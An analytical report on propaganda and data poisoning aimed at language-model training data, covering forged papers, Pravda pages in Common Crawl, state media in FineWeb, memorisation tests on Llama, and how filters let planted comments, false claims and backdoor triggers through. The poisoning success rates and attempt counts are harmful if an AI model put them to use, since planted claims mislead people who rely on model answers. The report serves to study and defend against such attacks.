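Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the Burke Institute was aimed at language models. Its operators concentrated on posts, replies and Telegram channels. Meta found that they had bought about $6,400 of adverts and made videos of invented analysts speaking to the camera, but had only roughly 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram. The Hanover Institute, with its llms.txt file, is a much clearer case of writing for models. An institute aimed at people can still end up in models' answers, as did the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front that poses as a human-rights group.

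### Forged papers and invented authors

The Burke Institute's operators also uploaded fabricated research papers, credited to fictitious authors, to genuine academic hosting platforms, according to Meta. This is the nearest known equivalent to the five forged papers about linden tea, though Meta doesn't say how many papers there were and describes the aim as laundering narratives into academia. A paper on such a platform is on the same domain as real scholarship, so readers, search engines and crawlers that collect academic PDFs could all treat it as genuine.

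Most forgery in science has a commercial motive. Paper mills produce fraudulent manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that more than 10,000 papers were retracted in 2023, a record it attributes largely to paper mills. About 8,000 came from a single publisher. Hijacked journals are the scholarly version of Doppelgänger. Somebody copies a real journal's title and website and charges authors to publish there.

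Paper mills try to fool editors, reviewers and the committees that hire and promote scientists. They have no particular interest in what chatbots say, and most of their papers are too obscure to be useful to a propagandist, but a model can still learn from them. All 10,000 of those papers would be a tiny fraction of the academic documents in a large corpus, but on a narrow subject with only a handful of papers, two or three fakes could be a large share. The retraction count is a poor guide to the number of fakes because it includes only papers that publishers caught. Unmarked copies of a retracted paper can also stay online.

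Language models have made invented authors easier to produce and sometimes easier to spot. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Pacifici, 2026) describes a preprint by researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw about two people who do not exist, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The pair appear in hundreds of AI-generated documents as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors. The documents come from unconnected producers, so the most likely explanation is that models tend to generate the same names when asked for an expert. A filter could look for names like these, but a forger could just as easily choose others.

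### A disease invented as a test

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, forged papers to see what chatbots would do with them. She and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, a discolouration around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts about it and placed two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not been peer reviewed.

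In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that she invented a university because she expected AI systems to rank universities highly as sources, and a named researcher because she expected them to value people above companies. She used the blog posts to make several sources seem to agree. She also left clues that should have alerted any attentive reader. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", the listed funders included Lord of the Rings, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up.

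By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to a Smithsonian magazine article based on earlier reporting in Nature. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms matched. The chatbots gave some of these answers to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

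The chatbot named the disease less readily when the question did not lead to it. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that if she described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. The forged papers supplied claims on a subject that no other text covered, but they did not displace well-documented diagnoses.

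She describes the result as an effect of training data, starting with Common Crawl. The first answers, from April 2024, probably came from web retrieval instead, because the papers had appeared at most a few months earlier and Copilot was built on Bing's web search. Models trained later could have learned the word from the same pages.

The experiment also cannot show that chatbots repeated the false claims because they were presented as academic research. Testing that would require planting similar invented diseases in different formats, some only in blog posts and some only in papers, and comparing the answers. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that the chatbots picked up "even the blogs". The hot-dog hoax also needed only one ordinary web page.

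The academic format also worked on people. An article in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Its writers almost certainly had not read the preprint's methods section. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation led chatbots to present the disease as real with more confidence. That is plausible, but she does not compare their answers before and after the citation.

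### Authority borrowed from real sites

The journal citation gave bixonimania the endorsement of a publication that its inventor did not control. Propagandists seek such endorsements too, and some pay for them. Meta describes a Russian network that placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on American news sites that publish for a fee. The network then advertised those articles and also promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about him.

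A Wikipedia citation can make a site look credible without anyone paying for it. When an article cites a Pravda page, readers may assume that somebody has checked the source. Text extraction may drop the footnote's web address, but it keeps the sentence that the footnote supports, so a model learns the claim as part of an encyclopaedia article. Such citations are weak evidence of a plan to reach models, or of any plan, because a volunteer editor could have found the page through a search engine and cited it in good faith.

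A site can also change hands while other people go on trusting it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined this risk in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Some large image collections were distributed as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the listed domains had lapsed, so anyone who bought them could change what later developers received. The team calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01 percent of the images in either of two popular collections. This attack is less useful against a text archive such as Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so a new owner can affect only future crawls. The team also pointed out that Wikipedia's periodic snapshots can preserve a false edit that volunteers remove soon afterwards.

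Developers can try to keep this material out of their models without knowing whom it was meant for. Meta (2025) treats the idea that the Pravda network targets training data as a hypothesis, and adds that influence operations build websites anyway, which developers could collect by accident. The company said it was blocking the network's domains from both training and retrieval. By 2026, Meta was describing a broader filter that excludes content from known influence operations and from sources linked to espionage. Blocking domains works well against leparisien.ltd, because the whole site is fake, but badly against a forged paper on a real academic platform or a false sentence in Wikipedia, where a developer would have to find the one bad document among millions of good ones.

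## How much state propaganda is in the training corpora

Two projects published in 2026 looked for state media in the text that language models learn from. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for a few known propaganda operations, then tried to get a large model to reproduce their articles. A university-led team counted pages from more than a thousand state-media addresses in filtered corpora available for training. Both projects measured models' exposure to this material but not its effect on them, because neither trained a model on the pages it found.

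### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab used Common Crawl's publicly searchable index to count saved pages from the Pravda network's English-language site. It found 37 in the whole archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes this to Common Crawl's software rating the domain more highly and therefore saving more of its pages. The thousandfold rise is less dramatic than it sounds because the count started near zero. Over the same period, the site added pages much faster than Common Crawl saved them.

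DFRLab did not count the network's editions in other languages, so dividing 40,000 by the 15 million articles that Nelly P. reports would not give the share that Common Crawl captured.

DFRLab also could not check whether a model had learned from the 40,000 pages. It needed a large base model, and it chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab instead tested the model on older material from other operations.

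### What Llama could recite

The clearest match in DFRLab's completion tests was a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false Kremlin story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. When given the article's opening, Llama continued it almost word for word. DFRLab thinks the likely reason is that Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times during 2023.

That explanation fits poorly with Meta's description of how it cleaned its data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept only the latest version of each web address, removed near-copies across the whole dataset, and then deleted lines that recurred more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. If the 17 captures shared one address, the first step would have removed 16 of them. More likely, several sites had copied the text from RT, and some of those copies escaped removal. *Quantifying Memorization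 Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation, but suggests that no method catches every copy in a very large dataset.

DFRLab concluded from its failed tests on Doppelgänger's Reliable Russian News, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages, that a site can be in Common Crawl without being in a model's training data. This is true, but the failed tests are weak evidence for it, because models can recite very little of their training data. Meta found in its own test that the 405B model exactly reproduced an average of 1.13 percent of sampled English passages.

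If every page from Reliable Russian News were in the training data, and the model had a 1.13 percent chance of reproducing each one, twenty attempts would all fail about 80 percent of the time. DFRLab's odds of success were somewhat better because it accepted near-matches, but it does not report how many articles it tried. Meta may have filtered out the pages, or Llama may have learned from them without memorising any.

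The tests on Glassbridge, the group of Chinese public-relations firms, gave mixed results. Llama could not complete the sites' articles, which depend on JavaScript and so reached Common Crawl without their text. But the sites also carry paid press releases in ordinary HTML. Llama reproduced almost word for word a 2023 release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War. It also supplied phone numbers and addresses from announcements connected to the firms.

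DFRLab presents the press releases as evidence that Llama was trained on Glassbridge material, but Llama could have learned their text elsewhere, without any page from a Glassbridge site in its training data. Companies pay to have the same press release appear on many sites, and DFRLab's own illustration of the CGTN announcement comes from PR Newswire, a mainstream distributor.

A completion test can show that a model learned a piece of text, but not which page the model learned it from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted those passages from the corpus and trained again from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40 percent of the passages when they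 had deleted only exact copies, and about 1 percent when they had also deleted approximate matches.

Most of the surviving passages either had near-copies or shorter fragments elsewhere in the corpus or were predictable, such as a counting sequence. A long news article is not predictable, so Llama's recitation is strong evidence that its corpus contained RT's article or something very close to it. The recitation is only weak evidence that the text came from RT's own site.

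### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, starting with State Media Monitor, a database of outlets graded by funding, ownership and editorial control. They sorted its seven grades into "controlled" and "independent" according to whether the outlets have editorial independence. The BBC, for example, counts as independent. They then used a language model to generate a candidate web address for each newspaper, channel or agency and checked the results by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses.

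They then extracted every page from those addresses in two public corpora. FineWeb is a filtered English version of Common Crawl covering 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages up to mid-2024. After they dropped countries and languages with very few pages, the resulting dataset, WORLDSTATEMEDIA, had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About 79 million are in English.

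State media accounts for very little of the English web text, at 0.36 percent of pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. But within that sliver, controlled outlets' share rose from 39 percent to 93 percent. Multiplying out the published percentages gives approximate page counts for the first and last crawls:

| | 2013 crawl | 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages in FineWeb | 215 million | 197 million |
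| Controlled state media | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Independent state media | 470,000 | 20,000 |

The number of pages from controlled outlets grew by about a sixth, while about 95 percent of the independent pages disappeared. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose from about 0.14 percent in 2013 to 0.18 percent in 2025. Their share was higher in early 2017, at nearly 0.4 percent, after the number of controlled pages jumped in late 2016. The 93 percent figure therefore does not mean that government propaganda has flooded the English web.

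A "controlled" outlet does not necessarily publish propaganda, and Li and colleagues say they do not judge any outlet's truthfulness. The category includes Al Jazeera and, because of a 2025 reclassification, Voice of America and its sister stations. As a result, the United States is the largest source of controlled English pages, with about 9.2 million, ahead of Russia with 8.26 million. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent, so the reclassification affects the exact level but not the trend.

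A developer who trains on all of FineWeb also gets a more balanced mix than the latest crawl contains. Adding up the country totals for all the crawls gives a controlled share of about 58 percent.

### Publishers that refuse crawlers

Controlled outlets' share rose from about 70 percent at the end of 2023 to 81 percent in the next crawl, in early 2024, and to 93 percent by mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to publishers opting out of web crawls. They infer this because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They did not check each broadcaster's robots.txt file, but other researchers have surveyed these files across the news industry.

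*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones and 9.1 percent of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler completely. Between 40 and 50 percent of the reputable sites restricted Common Crawl's crawler. The share of reputable sites barring an AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025, which matches the timing of the jump in FineWeb.

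A robots.txt file works only if crawlers obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite 2025 tests in which the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all obeyed it. Even if only a few sites block crawlers, many pages can be lost from the training data. Australia, Britain, Canada and Ireland supplied almost two-thirds of the independent English pages in WORLDSTATEMEDIA, probably through a handful of national broadcasters.

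Few publishers probably considered how blocking AI crawlers would affect the balance of propaganda in training data, and some may not have chosen to block them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) finds that many opt-outs come from the hosting platform's default settings. Even so, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 percent of outlets with high factual standards blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7 percent of those with low standards.

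The effect on a whole corpus is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that high-factual outlets supplied 0.46 percent of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 0.26 percent in 2025. But *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports that, as of January 2025, opt-outs had not changed the overall distribution of training data much. Both findings can be true because news is such a small part of the web that a corpus can lose many high-factual outlets and keep nearly the same proportions of shopping, technology and education. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked whether FineWeb's educational quality had declined and found that it had improved slightly.

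The losses mostly affect developers who depend on public archives. The Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers let OpenAI's crawlers in under licensing deals but block its competitors' crawlers. Open projects have no such deals, but they can still use pages that Common Crawl saved before a publisher opted out. That archive may shrink. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that American digital publishers have also asked Common Crawl to delete its old captures.

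### Languages with little text

State media makes up a far larger share of the text in some smaller languages. It supplies 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen, 7.8 percent of the Belarusian and 6.8 percent of the Khmer. The shares for Russian and Chinese are only 1.0 and 0.2 percent, because those languages have so much other text online.

A high share of state media is not always a sign of propaganda. State media also supplies 6.8 percent of Māori pages and 6.4 percent of Scottish Gaelic pages, all from independent public broadcasters. Even the Uyghur figure is hard to interpret, because controlled outlets published 58.5 percent of the Uyghur state-media pages and outlets without a label published the rest. The controlled share would also include any Uyghur pages in the dataset from American government stations.

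However, these languages are much easier to flood. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages. If someone planted 40,000 more and all of them passed the filters, they would make up almost a fifth of the Uyghur pages. The same number would be about 2.5 percent of the Basque pages, and 0.02 percent of the English pages in a single FineWeb crawl. DFRLab expects propaganda to have a clearer effect outside English. This is reasonable, although DFRLab did not count any pages in other languages.

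### Forty thousand pages in proportion

If all 40,000 Pravda pages were in a single Common Crawl release of about 2 billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. But DFRLab's starting figure of 37 covered the whole archive, so the 40,000 probably does too. Common Crawl says its archive holds over 300 billion pages, so the Pravda share would be about one in 7.5 million.

Russian state outlets have 8.26 million English pages in FineWeb, about 200 for every archived Pravda page. The Pravda sites copy much of their content from these outlets, so many of the 40,000 archived pages repeat claims that were already in the corpus. The network's posts from Telegram channels are more likely to contain new claims.

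The two counts are not strictly comparable, for several reasons:

- **Filtering.** The 8.26 million pages had passed FineWeb's filters and its removal of duplicates within each crawl. The 40,000 are raw captures, and nobody knows how many would survive the same treatment.
- **Repeats.** Common Crawl keeps returning to pages it has already saved. Of the 2.20 billion pages in Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 767.9 million had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. FineWeb keeps one copy per crawl, so the same article can appear many times. Li and colleagues found that counting each address once cuts the English collection from 79 million pages to 21 million. If Russian pages repeat at the average rate, the 8.26 million are about 2.2 million different pages.
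- **Dates.** The Russian total covers twelve years of crawling, whereas nearly all the Pravda captures date from a single year.

Removing the repeats raises the Pravda share to about one page for every 55 from Russian state outlets, and filtering would lower it again. Only a very large error would change the conclusion that the Pravda site is a minor source of Russian state narratives in English training text.

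How often a model is trained on the same propaganda article also depends on how its developers handle duplicates. FineWeb's creators kept copies from different crawls because models trained without them performed worse, so a model trained on FineWeb may be shown the same RT article once for every crawl that captured it. Olmo 3 and Llama 3 were trained on data with duplicates removed across the whole collection. Other developers exclude propaganda sites altogether. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's, from the training data for a multilingual model.

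### Will it "almost certainly" skew answers?

DFRLab writes that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That would require enough pages to pass a developer's filters, the model to learn their claims despite the other training data on the subject, and the effect to survive post-training. DFRLab tested none of these steps for Pravda pages. It should have been more cautious, since it had looked for traces of Doppelgänger and found none.

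The quantities do not support "almost certainly" either. Even the more generous count is only one page in 50,000. Graf and colleagues used one token in a thousand, 50 times that share, to shift a small model's brand preference. DFRLab also relies on the 250-document finding, which concerns backdoors.

Good evidence links a model's political stances to those in its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared three families of models with their training data on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (r = 0.88). But politically engaged documents made up an average of 5.4 percent of the pretraining collections, thousands of times the share of Pravda pages in a crawl. A correlation across eight issues also can't show that the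 documents caused the models' stances.

Experiments on memorisation suggest that a small amount of text matters less as the corpus grows. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into training data between one and 256 times and trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a passage better when it made up a larger share of the corpus, and could forget passages that did not reappear later in training. Llama 3's corpus had 15.6 trillion tokens, about 31 times as many as the larger *Hubble* corpus. But Wei and colleagues mostly measured whether models retained specific text. A model might still absorb a claim that thousands of pages express in different words, even if it could not recite any of them.

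DFRLab's prediction is most plausible for data voids, such as a made-up phone call or a minor dispute in Mali, where Pravda pages could be most of the text on the subject. It is less plausible for Crimea. Russian state outlets, Western news organisations and Wikipedia already supply a great deal of English text on Crimea, so a few more copies of the Russian position would add little.

Even a perfect recitation would not show that a model would present a claim as true, since a model can recite a page of *Dracula* without asserting that vampires exist. Llama can finish RT's article about laboratories when given its opening, but DFRLab does not report asking it whether the story is true. State media can also influence a chatbot's answers without any training, when the chatbot searches the web. Li and colleagues found that models' answers on territorial disputes shifted towards a country's claims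 when the models retrieved that country's state media.

Researchers could test DFRLab's prediction by searching the Olmo 3 corpus for Pravda pages that passed every filter, then training one model with those pages and another without them to measure their effect. The corpus is public, and Ceron and colleagues have already sampled nearly half a million of its documents. Hannah Waight and colleagues have tried a similar test with scripted Chinese state news that they found in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus.

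## What data cleaning removes and what it lets through

Counts of archived pages show how much propaganda a crawler collected, but not how much of it a developer's filters would then discard. In HALFLIFE, published in July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated those losses for one kind of planted text, comments on other people's websites. They traced the comments through the cleaning steps that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3.

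### From 190,000 attempts to 250 documents

Many websites print what their readers write, so a propagandist can put text on a respectable page without owning it. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites. They took pages that Common Crawl had saved in December 2025, replaced the readers' comments with invented questions and answers of about 38 words, and processed the pages as a developer would. This gave them a number for each of the three terms in their formula, which are placement, capture and filtering:

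P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A scan of 181,857 pages found comments on 3.4 percent of them. The software that extracts readable text from the HTML kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters. An attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page therefore has about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the corpus. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, which doesn't match the product of these three rates.

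To get n documents into the corpus, an attacker has to try about n / P(included) pages. Graf and colleagues set n at 250, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in an earlier experiment. That makes 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. The 5.5 percent combines three filters, which the table shows separately:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | | 190,000 |
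| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts fail only because the page has no comments, so about 6,500 comments are actually posted. But not every page that displays comments accepts them from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 23 percent had a form that needed no account. If an attacker can use only those pages, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03 percent and the number of attempts rises to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also stop some comments, but the team could not measure how many without posting on live sites.

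Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13 percent with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in the Olmo 3 data. The comparison makes the threat look larger than it is, because to reach 0.13 percent of a whole crawl, an attacker would have to comment on every page that takes comments, about 75 million pages in a crawl of 2.2 billion.

The filters removed more than 94 percent of the pages with planted comments, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the comments. Of these pages, 5.5 percent passed, compared with 7.2 percent when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place. They do not consider the difference significant, although the first rate is nearly a quarter lower. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. One comment claiming that gravity does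 not exist in Australia passed every filter.

Owners of propaganda sites can skip the first step, since they control the whole page. If English Pravda pages passed the filters as often as the comment pages did, about 5,400 of the 40,000 that DFRLab counted would get through the rules and the quality filter. Removing duplicates would then reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. This is a rough guess, because machine-translated news pages may pass at quite different rates from blogs with comments. The rates also come from a single pipeline, and companies with their own crawlers and filters may discard much more or much less.

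### Adverts and rewritten pages

Adverts also let outsiders put words on other people's pages, but they proved useless for planting text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. None held a text advert, and about 93 percent were empty placeholders, because the advert loads only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page that text extraction does not read. The only readable text in the slots was stray code or Google's automatic topic suggestions.

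The study did not cover paid articles. Site owners publish these as ordinary text, so the flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev that a Russian network placed on American news sites would only have to pass the usual filters.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step on four kinds of planted text, in pages that had already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of the documents. Random characters, meant to make a model produce gibberish, survived in 1.2 percent, and passages that repeated a question word for word survived in 1.0 percent. The fourth kind combined a trigger phrase with harmful answers. The answers survived in 70.0 percent of documents, but the trigger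 survived in only 6.7 percent.

Rewriting training text changes its wording but keeps its meaning, so it works well against backdoors that depend on an exact phrase but poorly against planted false claims. It can even make a false claim seem more credible by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopaedic prose.

### Filters that take account of who can post

Graf and colleagues propose two defences that target comments more directly. Comment-aware extraction would remove readers' comments from a page before training or filter them separately. Provenance-aware filtering would flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight. A developer could also compare successive captures of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. The team did not test any of these.

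Each defence would also discard good text, because comments include corrections, expert answers and ordinary conversation, which a chatbot needs to learn from. Provenance-aware filtering would also penalise a careful article because of the comment box beneath it. Neither defence would work against the Pravda sites, whose operators write or copy the whole page.

### What a quality score measures

A quality classifier, like the one for Olmo 3, scores a page by its resemblance to a set of reference documents. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier would give a page x the score

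s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a page among the reference documents, and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it among ordinary web pages. The score is close to 1 for a page far more typical of the reference set, and 0.5 for a page equally typical of both. Because the formula doesn't measure truth, a well-written page that says linden tea prevents kidney stones would score about the same as an equally good one that says it does not.

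Developers have good reason to use these scores anyway. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on progressively stricter selections, and the models generally did better on school science questions, but some surprisingly got worse at predicting the reference documents. The researchers conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing noise, and that its scores reflect similarity of style or subject more than quality. Removing noise in this sense would not remove a well-written false claim.

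Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether such a score rises with factual reliability. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, which used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as its reference set. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and samples this large would have revealed a big difference. However, the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate stories.

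The same filter's scores did vary with the writers' backgrounds. Among American high school newspapers, those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. For essays from an English-language exam, the question the student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did.

Newer classifiers use different reference texts but still do not check facts. The Reddit explanations in the Olmo 3 reference set follow a method from *DataComp-LM* (2024), which picked the top-voted answers. Readers can upvote an explanation that is wrong. Another common approach is to have a large language model grade sample pages for educational value, from 0 to 5, and train a small classifier to predict the grades.

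Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much those educational scores depend on presentation. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten pages higher average scores. One average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 and another from 1.17 to 1.60. With a pass mark of 3, between 5 and 7 percent of pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

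So style affects a page's score, but better style alone seldom keeps a page from being removed. Part of the increase may be deserved, since a clearer page can be better training material. The large model that supplied the grades also scored pages higher than human raters did, by an average of 0.77 points on a set of 100 pages. The typical gap may be smaller, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most with rewriting.

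The French-English model family in *Gaperon* (2025) is a partial exception. Its developers had a language model grade pages partly on accuracy, credible sources and the absence of misinformation, then trained a smaller classifier on the grades. This should catch some obvious nonsense. But the grading model was given only the page, so it could assess whether a claim sounded accurate but could not check it. The credible-sources criterion might even favour a forged paper with a full bibliography over an honest page with none.

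The score also affects how often a page appears in the training data. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the worst 40 percent of pages are dropped and the best 5 percent appear seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes the same approach with twenty quality tiers. HALFLIFE counts a page as either included or excluded, so it does not capture this difference. A forged article that reached the top tier could have several times the influence of a planted comment on a mediocre blog.

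Copying can also increase a page's weight. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates but recorded how many copies of each document they had found. Their filters had rejected fewer of the documents with a moderate number of copies, so they treated moderate copying as a sign of quality and repeated such documents up to ten times in training. They generally did not repeat documents that had appeared only once or a very large number of times. Under the strictest deduplication rules, a model would train on a copied article only once, but under this method it may train on the article several times.

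### How TildeOpen filtered Russian text

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, deliberately tried to remove propaganda from its training data. The March 2026 paper *TildeOpen LLM* describes training a model with 30 billion weights on 34 European languages. The company used two filters, one by source and one by topic.

The source filter covered every language. It removed domains on public and in-house blacklists, including the Pravda network, outlets under EU sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. Tilde describes complying with the sanctions and national restrictions as a legal duty rather than an editorial choice.

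The team still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so it added the topic filter for Russian alone. Software grouped the documents into 200 clusters by which words tend to occur together. The team then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

Tilde reasons that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison and the law restricts what people can publish about LGBT subjects. Text on these topics therefore probably leans towards the state's position, even when no propagandist wrote it. Blocking a list of propaganda sites would not remove this bias, because it also appears in ordinary forums and local news.

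But deleting text by topic removes both sides of an argument, so an exiled journalist's article against the war would go along with a state broadcaster's article in favour of it. Propaganda about the economy or vaccines could stay if it fell into other clusters. The filter covered only Russian, so a Pravda article translated into Polish or Latvian would also get through if it appeared on a site that no blacklist included. Tilde acknowledges that the strict filtering may have left the model with less social and cultural nuance.

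Nobody knows whether any of this changed the model's answers. Tilde did not train a comparison model without the filters, which would have been very expensive, as the main training run took about 1.5 million GPU hours. Its tests covered grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions and translation, but not political bias, and Tilde warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A smaller comparison would be affordable, since Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights in about nine hours on four computing nodes.

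### Source lists compared with quality scores

A blocklist of sources can remove well-written propaganda that a quality score would keep. FineWeb contains more than eight million English pages from Russian state outlets that passed its filters. Its creators never set out to exclude them. The blocklist for FineWeb-2 covers only adult sites, and the one for Olmo 3 covers adult sites and spam. A developer who wants to keep RT out of the training data has to add its domain to the blocklist.

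A list of unreliable sites covers only those someone has thought to include. *CRED-1* (2026) combines two public lists of unreliable domains, one with 825 entries and the other with 2,040. Only 193 domains are on both. The lists differ in purpose, which explains some of the mismatch, but a developer who relied on either one would miss most of the sites on the other. New sites are also a problem because operators such as TigerWeb can set up dozens in minutes.

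Even a complete list of propaganda sites would miss much of the propaganda, because the same claims appear on other sites. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, collected 2,183 search results in nine languages for queries about common pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained readers judged that 18 percent of the pages supported the narrative. A blocklist combining four public lists of propaganda domains missed most of those pages, many of which were on mainstream sites. The researchers deliberately searched for these narratives and worded about half of the queries in the propagandists' terms, so the 18 percent is not an estimate for the whole web.

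A language model that reads the page can do better than a list. In the same test, the strongest model reached an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that were flagged correctly with the share of pages that should have been flagged and were, and a perfect score is 1. Classifiers trained for the task reached only about 0.5, and smaller language models often mistook pages that discussed a narrative for pages that supported it.

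Such reading is hard at the scale of a training corpus. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, describes a fairly small language model that graded 96.5 pages a second, which the MoganBert developers found too slow. At that speed, one machine would need more than twelve years to grade the 38.8 billion documents left after the first round of Olmo 3 filtering. The MoganBert developers instead trained a much simpler classifier to imitate the language model. The classifier was about 90 times faster and matched its grades on 94.4 percent of a new batch.

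Reading for content also means deciding which opinions count as propaganda. One question Tonneau and colleagues used was whether sanctions on Russia mainly hurt the European Union. A writer can honestly believe that they do, and removing the page would narrow the range of opinion in the corpus. The trained readers agreed only moderately with one another, and disagreed most about narratives that depend on interpretation, such as whether the Russian economy is stable.

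Quality scores work better against floods of gibberish, keyword spam and badly assembled pages, which they can remove from any domain, including a newly registered one. Two Polish projects do this with measures of style alone. The classifier in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) uses stylistic features and formatting, and the one in *PLLuM* (2025) uses counts of characters, words and sentences. They matched human quality labels 94 and 96 percent of the time. Both are good at telling tidy text from messy text, but they would probably miss Storm-1516's machine-written articles, which are tidy.

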